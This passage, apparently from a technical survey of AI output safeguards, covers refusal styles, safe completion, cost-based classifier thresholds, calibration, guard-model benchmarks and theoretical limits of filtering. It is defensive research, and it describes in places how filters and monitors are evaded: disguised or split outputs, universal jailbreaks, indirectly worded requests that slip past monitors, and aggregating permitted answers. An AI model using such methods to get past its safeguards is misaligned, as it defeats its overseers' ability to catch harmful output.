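Redaction preserves more of the answer than a refusal does, and works best when the sensitive part is short and separate from the rest. A delivery update is almost as useful with the card number masked. But if someone asks what Priya Shah earns and the system answers "[name] earns £82,400", it has masked the wrong part, because the reader already knows the name. Redaction is harder to apply to harmful instructions, because the steps that remain may still be useful to an attacker.

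Safe completion trains the model to leave out harmful details in the first place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contrasts it with training a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. With safe completion, the model learns to be as helpful as possible within the safety policy. If asked about a dangerous virus, for instance, it might explain how the disease spreads and how doctors treat it, but not how to grow the virus in a laboratory.

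This suits dual-use subjects, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed instructions may not be. It also relies less on guessing the user's intentions. OpenAI reports that the method improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. OpenAI compared a GPT-5 model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments, which are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 differ in other ways too.

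An output classifier is still useful after safe completion because the model can misjudge how much detail is safe. A user can also combine harmless-looking answers to a series of follow-up questions, which an exchange classifier may catch.

### How users judge refusals and partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot responses. Before each response, participants read a neutral question and a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. One question was a request for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a light-hearted book or to turn the jokes into something offensive.

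The responses came in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer, and a full answer. Participants rated them on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

Full answers did best. Partial answers came second, lowering the positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with a reason and offers of related information fell between partial answers and flat refusals. The assigned motive made almost no difference overall, and the response's fit with the participant's expectations mattered much more.

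For an operator, this suggests that the form of a refusal deserves as much attention as its wording. But the partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing, and some participants may have rated them well because they didn't notice the omission. A user who relies on such an answer for a medical or legal decision could be worse off than one who gets a clear refusal and looks elsewhere. An answer that states what it leaves out might be less popular, but it would avoid this problem.

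The participants were also playing a role, so they had no real task for a refusal to interrupt. Each rated one prewritten response at a time, so the experiment couldn't measure the annoyance of several refusals in one conversation. Zheng and colleagues recognise these limits. The ranking of the styles is probably more reliable than the size of the differences.

They also found that nine language models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest, so training on those scores would discourage the style participants liked best after a full answer. All nine models predate GPT-5, whose safe-completion training rewards helpful answers that stay within the policy.

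## What theory says about thresholds and the limits of filtering

Every output classifier needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold, provided the operator can say how bad each kind of mistake is. Results from computer science and cryptography show that, under certain assumptions, some harmful responses would get past an output classifier at any useful threshold.

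### The cost rule

Suppose a response has probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the response then has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Withholding is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

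*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. In the simple version, only the ratio between the two costs matters:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Withhold when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

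At the last ratio, the system should withhold a response that is 99.5% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

The threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If falling back to a weaker model does a fifth as much damage to a harmless user as a refusal, C_FP falls to a fifth and the threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.02%. An operator with a milder response to flags can therefore justify flagging more.

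Adding a second check creates two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, a 2025 paper on risk in classifiers, derives them for human review that carries a fixed penalty and is never wrong. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 999 for a miss and 0.1 for a review, the system should release responses whose probability of being harmful is below about 0.01%, block those above 90%, and send the rest for review. Human reviewers and automated second checks both make mistakes, so the best range for review is probably narrower.

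### Why the scores must be calibrated

The cost rule works only if about 1% of the responses that score 1% are harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a guard model as perfectly calibrated if its confidence in its labels matches the share that are correct, at every level of confidence. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration describes groups of decisions and, as Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, guarantees nothing about any single decision.

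The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the labels into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of labels in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard model labels 800 responses with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, then labels 200 more with an average confidence of 65% and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average errors between 9.5% and 26% for ten existing guard models.

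A classifier can have a very low ECE and still be too inaccurate for the cost rule. Suppose that 1% of the responses scoring 0.1% are harmful. This gap adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the ECE. But if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, releasing such a response has an expected cost of about 10, compared with about 1 for withholding it. The ECE also depends on how testers choose the bins. For an operator with a fixed threshold, accuracy near that threshold matters far more than the average, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that scores elsewhere only have to fall on the correct side of it. Calibration across the whole range becomes useful when the costs or the mix of traffic change, because the operator can then calculate a new threshold without retraining the classifier.

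Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident scores. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*, before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

Dividing a logit of 4 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, which lowers the probability from 98% to 88%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature reduced a guard model's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

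Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make a classifier better at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. It can still change which responses a fixed threshold blocks. A logit of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%, below a threshold of 0.1%. Dividing the logit by 2 raises the probability to about 0.7%, so the system would withhold the response.

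A single temperature may also fit badly at very low or high scores, where the threshold falls when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Brom and Weigang found this with a general-purpose decision model. The method also can't help much when a model gives almost no intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard model that reasons before answering and gives 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost no decisions.

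### Starting from a false positive budget

Operators can rarely quantify the harm a miss would cause, so many instead maximise recall within a fixed limit on the false positive rate, as Sharma and colleagues did. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because only their order matters. With 10,000 harmless conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among those conversations.

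The 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues used limits all flags, both correct and mistaken. It is probably close to a limit on mistaken flags alone, because their classifiers look for content about weapons of mass destruction, which few people discuss with a chatbot.

A budget also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states it. If one in every 1,000 responses scoring just above the threshold is harmful, the operator is treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. People could read a sample of these borderline responses to check whether the operator really accepts that ratio, though the sample would have to be large.

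The false positive rate in use can differ from the budget by chance. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 10,000 harmless scores, the true rate will be between about 0.05% and 0.17% in 95% of such samples. Smaller samples make the rate less predictable. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of guard models for robot instructions, set thresholds using 71 harmless instructions, so each threshold depended on the one or two that scored highest.

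*ConformalGuard* (2026) warns that the usual method of tuning a threshold on a validation set doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Statistical methods can provide a guarantee if new traffic resembles the sample. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between keeping an error rate below a limit on average and keeping it there with high probability. In the example above, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score keeps the false positive rate within 0.1% on average. An operator who wants to be 95% sure would need to use the fifth-highest score, which lowers recall. With fewer than about 3,000 harmless examples, even the highest score wouldn't be enough.

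Brom and Weigang tested how much this caution matters for a different target, a minimum accuracy on the cases a model decides without human help. Thresholds chosen from the observed accuracy alone missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method with a statistical guarantee met it in all 190. But the guarantee didn't hold for different traffic. A threshold set for Jev on English text met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

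The opposite rule limits misses and then lets through as many harmless requests as possible. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to a general-purpose model used as a guard, by searching for instructions that keep the missed-attack rate below a limit. Cunningham and colleagues used similar reasoning when they set their first-stage classifier's threshold to send nearly all known attacks to the next stage. Limiting misses seems more appropriate for the worst harms, but it requires a good sample of attacks, and attackers have an incentive to try ones that aren't in the sample.

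### The safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin for cybersecurity amounts to a deliberately low threshold, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch, accepting more false alarms so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

The cost rule can justify such a margin, since it means blocking some content that is probably harmless whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic describes the margin in words and diagrams but gives no probability or cost ratio, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is the right size.

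Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that it limits the damage from jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers the logit of every response by 3, a filter with a threshold of 50% would release responses that originally scored as high as 95%. A filter with a threshold of 0.1% would release only those that originally scored up to about 2%, nearly all of which are harmless if the scores are accurate. A stronger jailbreak could still push the scores of clearly harmful responses below the threshold.

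The margin can also shrink when a developer learns more about its classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes post-launch updates that made the biology classifier flag far fewer harmless requests. The new boundary still blocks some content that Anthropic considers very likely benign.

### When harm is rare

In the earlier example, one response in 100 was unfit for release, and most flags were already wrong. Suppose instead that only 10 responses in 100,000 are harmful and the classifier has 90% recall, so it catches 9 of them. The number of wrong flags depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

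| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Raising recall to 100% would add only one correct flag, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 90 false ones. In practice, the stricter threshold needed for that lower rate would also miss more harmful responses.

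Low precision alone doesn't show that a threshold is too low. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier blocks about 11 harmless responses for every harmful one, which is worthwhile if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But that average includes harmful responses that the stricter threshold, with its 0.01% rate, would also catch. Suppose the stricter threshold catches 7 harmful responses and the looser one catches 9. The looser one then blocks 90 more harmless responses to catch 2 more harmful ones, or 45 for each, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

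Rarity also changes what a score means. Developers often train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for this, assuming that harmful examples look the same in both settings and harmless ones do too. In terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in live traffic) / (odds of harm in the training data)

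If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that a response is harmful. If only 10 in 100,000 live responses are harmful, correcting for that rate lowers the probability to about 1%. At the same rate, a threshold of 0.1% probability in live traffic corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 91%, so a threshold that looks high can be very cautious.

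Harm is rarer in some subjects than in others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses estimates from WildChat of the share of harm in four categories. The table applies the same hypothetical classifier, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, to 100,000 responses with those shares.

| Category | Harmful | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
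| Self-harm | 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 126 | 100 | 56% |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 711 | 99 | 88% |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 5,337 | 94 | 98% |

The same classifier would be wrong about most of the responses it flags for self-harm but right about nearly all of those it flags for sexual content. A single precision figure for all four categories would mostly reflect sexual content, which accounts for 86% of the harmful responses.

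### Why one threshold doesn't suit every category

Elkan's credit card example shows how much the best threshold can vary within one system. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

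Harm categories differ in the same way. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, helping someone build a weapon costs 999, and releasing a mild insult costs 4. The best thresholds are 0.1% for weapons and 20% for insults. A single threshold of 1% would be wrong for both:

- A response with a 0.5% chance of helping to build a weapon would get through, at an expected cost of about 5. Withholding it would have cost about 1.
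- A response with a 10% chance of containing an insult would be blocked, at an expected cost of 0.9. Releasing it would have cost 0.4.

Some false alarms also do more harm than others. Needlessly blocking an answer about an overdose could harm someone in an emergency, whereas blocking a joke probably wouldn't. An operator that sets a separate false-alarm limit for each category also has to watch the total, because ten categories with limits of 0.1% each could together block up to 1% of harmless traffic.

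With sensitivity tiers, the cost depends on how far the response is above the reader's tier. Suppose a reader may see Internal material, a needless block costs 1, and disclosure costs 5 for Confidential material and 500 for Secret material. The system can compare the expected costs for two responses that are each 90% likely to be Internal:

| Chance of Confidential | Chance of Secret | Cost of releasing | Cost of withholding | Best action |
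|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Release |
| 9% | 1% | 5.45 | 0.90 | Withhold |

If two responses each have a 10% chance of being too sensitive for a reader, a classifier that gives only that figure can't distinguish between them. A system that handles several sensitivity tiers therefore needs a probability for each tier.

### What filters can't guarantee

All these rules assume that harmful responses tend to score higher than harmless ones. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can always tell the two apart. They begin with computer programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the rules allow all behaviour or none.

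The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still be right about most programs, or it can block every program it can't show to be safe, though it would then block many safe ones too.

Their second result covers texts of limited length. It relies on three assumptions:

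1. The model can rewrite its output using any reversible transformation that the user specifies.
2. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter doesn't know which transformation the user has in mind.
3. The filter must treat a transformed version of a forbidden text as forbidden too.

Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so the only consistent rules are to permit every text or to permit none.

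The proof is sound, but the third assumption is very demanding because it requires the filter to block any text that might be a disguise, however unlikely that is. Under the cost rule, the decision would instead depend on the likelihood of a disguise. Models also don't carry out transformations perfectly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that split up requests and disguised outputs, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

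This second result applies to filters that judge only the output. Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly apply to a system that reads inputs and outputs together, such as an exchange classifier. They didn't consider methods that use the model's internal activations, such as probes, but they doubt anyone could guarantee that those would work reliably.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters with limited computing time. Its main theorem, about prompt filters, relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. If such puzzles exist, then for some models an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the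 puzzle and the filter doesn't.

The assumption about speed is realistic because developers want filters that need much less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for filters with far more computing time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses.

Their theorem about output filters is closer to the systems described here, because the filter receives both the prompt and the response and may use more computing time than the model. They show that for any model there is a second model, and a definition of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that neither the model nor the filter can consult whatever determines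 whether an output is harmful, although both may have learned from examples.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result matters more when a response's harm depends on consequences that are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. It therefore has little bearing on how well a classifier can recognise ordinary instructions for making a nerve agent.

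The theorems show only that some models defeat every efficient filter of the kind considered. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof are contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities that look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million using a flaw that had once seemed far-fetched. Such attacks are a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure. But the broader conclusion Ball and colleagues draw, that external filters can't make AI safe, goes beyond the theorems, because a particular model may have no such hidden behaviour.

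### When permitted answers add up

A filter can classify every response correctly and still fail to prevent harm. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user may be able to combine permitted answers from separate conversations into something the filter would have blocked. In the extreme case, their argument applies to any output filter that permits more than one distinct output. Combining answers often requires a knowledgeable user, though, since a model that will print every letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to write.

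Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a series of answers helps an attacker. They compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversation:

leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although both are ninefold increases. The weighting reflects the much greater danger of someone being almost sure of the answer.

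They then prove a limit on the total leakage. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each answer below ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic. In that case, to keep the total from 100 answers below 1, the safeguard would have to keep the leakage from each answer below 0.01.

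Such a guarantee can make a system much less useful to harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a safeguard that randomly replaces some answers with an empty one. If the worst possible answer leaks 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, the system can give a real answer only 2% of the time, and its usefulness falls to 2% of what it was. They also prove a more general trade-off for any safeguard that meets the limit. The loss is greatest when harmless users want the same knowledge as attackers, as is common with dual-use subjects.

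The researchers also ran a test with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using Llama Guard 3 to filter both prompts and answers. Using an attacking model to send related, permitted questions extracted more information than a standard jailbreak did. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. Choosing the right answer on a test is much easier than making a weapon, so the result is better evidence of leaked information than of real danger.

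Confidential data poses a similar problem, usually called aggregation. In the earlier example, a Confidential board paper said that the York warehouse would close in June. Suppose an assistant has access to three Internal documents: one says that York's lease ends in June, another lists no York shifts after June, and the third offers York staff jobs in Leeds. Anyone who reads all three can guess that the warehouse is closing. Inheritance would still label a summary of them Internal, because that is the highest tier among its sources.

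An organisation could give certain combinations of facts a higher tier, but it would have to know which ones matter. A collection of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Checking what each reader has already received might help, although the assistant may not know what that reader has learned elsewhere.

Privacy researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to anonymise data by removing names. As Glukhov and colleagues explain, a rare combination of the remaining details could still identify a person, especially when combined with other sources. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, so that no individual's data has much effect on the results. Noise is acceptable in a statistic about thousands of people, but an office assistant can't usefully add it to the date a lease ends.

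### Useful without being perfect

Filters may still be useful despite these results. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, where people often reduce risks they can't eliminate. They recommend measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic also considers it probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find and to have other safeguards ready when one succeeds.

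An imperfect filter can still help when an attacker needs several answers. Suppose the attacker needs eight separate answers and the filter misses each with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting all eight on the first try is one in 100 million. The attacker can try again, but repeated flags give the developer a reason to investigate the account. The calculation fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject, because the misses are not independent. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated misses.

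The argument is weaker for confidential data. An attacker may need many correct answers to make a weapon, but a single leaked password can do all the damage. Delaying the leak may still help if the organisation can change the password in time, but this doesn't work for someone's medical history, which can't be changed.

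## Tests of harm classifiers on labelled examples

To test a harm classifier, researchers collect responses, have people or AI models label each one as harmful or safe, and see which ones the classifier flags. They then measure the share of harmful responses it misses and the share of safe ones it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging increases the first share and reduces the second, so comparing two classifiers' recall (the share of harmful responses they flag) only makes sense if they flag about the same share of safe responses.

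Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared eight harm classifiers on labelled responses. The researchers work for Reflection, which built one of the eight, also called Iris Content Guard. They took requests ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful and had other models answer them, including some altered so that they no longer refuse. Three AI judges labelled each answer by majority vote. The final test set has 4,338 responses, 1,040 of them harmful.

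### Guard models on responses

The table shows each model at its default setting and at the lowest thresholds that flag at most 5% and 10% of safe responses. Recall at default settings is calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false alarm counts. Qwen3Guard appears twice because its "controversial" label can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose).

| Model | Harmful caught, default | Safe flagged, default | Harmful caught at 5% limit | Harmful caught at 10% limit |
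|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 95% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 71% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 50% | 1.7% | 64.9% | 77.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 63% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 68% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 61% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 92% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
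| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 12.2% | 39.5% | 76.2% |

The last three are general-purpose models that received Reflection's policy as a prompt and reasoned about each case. At their default settings, they catch nearly as many harmful responses as Iris but flag about twice as many safe ones. At the 5% limit, DeepSeek's recall falls from 94% to 31%. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removes most of the correct flags. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a similar problem in a guard model for images and text, which kept about a tenth of its recall when the limit was 1%.

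More reasoning doesn't reliably help. With less reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B caught 57% of harmful responses at the 5% limit, up from 40%, and DeepSeek also improved, but GLM got worse.

Iris's lead is probably smaller in other settings. Reflection trained it on the same policy that the test labels follow, while the other models read that policy in a prompt, except Qwen3Guard, which used its own. On public test sets, from which the researchers removed examples whose labels conflicted with the policy, Iris's average F1 was slightly below the best reasoning model's. The researchers chose each threshold using the same responses on which they measured recall, but when they repeated the test with separate groups of conversations, no model's recall changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

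Reflection designed Iris for reviewing stored conversations, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't stop a user from getting an answer. A 5% false positive rate would be hard to justify in a filter that blocks responses, though the rate on ordinary traffic might be lower.

Guard models rank differently in other tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 90 on responses to XSTest, a set of questions designed to expose needless refusals, and 68 on responses from BeaverTails. WildGuard scored 95 and 84 on the same two sets. Its extra detection seems to come with more false alarms. On a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%.

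A poor F1 score can also come from a badly placed threshold. On one set of responses, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma has an F1 of 26 but scores 91 out of 100 on a measure that averages precision across all thresholds. It ranks harmful responses well but flags too few of them at the standard 50% threshold, so an operator could improve its F1 greatly by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

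### Which harms they miss

Results differ widely between harm categories, which the averages don't show. This table uses the overall 5% limit from the previous test. The last column gives the best result from any of the other models, so its figures come from several models.

| Category | Harmful responses | Caught by Iris | Caught by the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 79 | 94.9% | 43.0% |
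| Self-harm | 74 | 93.2% | 51.4% |
| Biological weapons | 97 | 87.6% | 53.6% |
| Violence | 58 | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| Cyber offence | 75 | 97.3% | 77.3% |
| Chemical weapons | 120 | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Sexual content | 52 | 98.1% | 96.2% |

Sexual content is probably easy to detect because its words usually identify it. Advice that endangers a child or someone at risk of self-harm can use ordinary language, and a general guard model may have seen few examples of it.

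The small samples make the exact percentages uncertain. Iris caught 50 of the 58 violent responses, which is consistent with a true recall of about 75% to 93%. Ovalle and colleagues also don't break down the false alarms by category. High recall on chemical weapons might come with many false alarms on ordinary chemistry, which a single overall rate would not show.

Iris scores each response separately for each harm category. The score for the correct category alone caught 91.5% of harmful responses, compared with 93.2% for all the scores together. An operator could therefore set different thresholds for weapons and insults without missing many harmful responses because Iris put them in the wrong category.

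### Measured calibration

Most guard models learn to predict a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", from the text. LLaDA-Guard, the model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, works in the opposite direction. It hides some of the words in a response and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the response is unsafe and then assuming that it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two:

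score = ln *P*(response | prompt, unsafe) − ln *P*(response | prompt, safe)

If safe and unsafe responses are equally common, this score is the logit of the probability that the response is unsafe. Scoring this way is meant to make the model account for the whole response rather than classify it from one alarming phrase.

LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error averaged 8.8 percentage points over tests of prompts and responses, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. It also made fewer mistakes with more than 90% confidence than the other leading models. Such mistakes matter most in practice because moving the threshold a little won't correct them. The prompt changed LLaDA-Guard's verdict on a response in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for WildGuard.

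General-purpose models can be much worse calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, found calibration errors ranging from 12.7 points for OLMo-2-7B to 36.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama flagged too much, so its error was only 3 points on harmful items but 73 on harmless ones. OLMo missed more harmful content than any other model despite having the lowest average error, so choosing a moderator by that average would have meant choosing the one with the most misses.

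### OpenAI's monitor for biology and cybersecurity

The figures so far describe models that anyone can download, but OpenAI has also published recall figures for the two-tier monitor it uses with GPT-5.6. The test cases were deliberately difficult and included borderline conversations from real traffic, cases that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the cases.

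| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on generations | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column assumes that "overall" means at least one of the two checks flagged the case, and that all three recall figures come from the same cases. OpenAI doesn't state either assumption. In biology, the prompt check misses 12.3% of cases and the generation check misses 10.3%. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of cases (0.123 × 0.103), but both miss 5.2%. In cybersecurity, both miss 19.4%, compared with 5.1% if the misses were independent.

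Under these assumptions, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 75% of all cases but only about 4% of those the generation check missed. Some overlap is expected because a conversation that the first tier doesn't flag as cybersecurity never reaches the second. The safety reasoner probably also misclassifies the same borderline cases whether it reads the question or the answer. The prompt check adds little recall, but it may still be worthwhile if it stops a conversation earlier.

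OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the monitor. A monitor that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall, so these figures don't show how often the monitor will block a biologist's legitimate work, and they can't be used to compare it with the guard models above. Recall is probably higher on more blatant misuse.

### Do monitors catch anything the model wouldn't refuse?

A prompt monitor adds little safety if it flags only requests that the model would refuse anyway. Two studies from 2026 examine this at a fixed false alarm rate, using prompts rather than responses.

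Karne set seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. He then prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same intent but wording that ranged from indirect to blunt. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of those 340, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the seven monitors, caught 55%. The monitors and the model both seemed to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they failed on the same requests.

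Adding a second monitor didn't solve this. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, as also seems to happen with OpenAI's two checks. When a request was flagged if either monitor flagged it, and each pair's combined false alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

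Retraining worked better but created new false alarms. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of some of the harmful requests, which raised its recall from 24% to 98% on new indirect requests that the model answers. But the guard began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data reduced this to about 1%, with recall at 89%. The retrained guard still wrongly flagged 9% of harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before retraining.

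In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treated each model's refusals as a classifier. They tested 15 models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded to disguise the harm or to make a harmless request look suspicious. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set each activation monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

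Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts, caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it used activations from the end of the user's request, which is worse than relying on refusals. When it used activations from just before the model began its reply, it caught 44% and typically outperformed the same model's refusals by about 7 percentage points.

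Much of that advantage seems to come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard phrases, so a refusal in unusual words counted as an answer. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The activations just before the reply also reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the monitor was largely detecting refusals that the phrase search had missed.

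Tests on responses partly avoid this problem, since a refusal is a safe response and every harmful response in the test was written by a model. But the model being guarded might never write those responses. Ovalle and colleagues deliberately used some models that don't refuse, so a well-trained model might decline to give some of the harmful answers in their test.

These results also don't show that an output classifier would miss the answers to indirect requests. For 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, two AI graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. The answers may be much more explicit than the requests, but neither study ran an output classifier on those answers.

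### Does judging the output reduce needless refusals?

OutGuard, Li and Zhan's system for models that take images and text, is designed to predict whether the model's response will be harmful. Small classifiers use the activations for the response at several layers of the model and vote on the result. Five AI models labelled each response in the training data as harmful or safe, and refusals and warnings counted as safe even when the request was dangerous.

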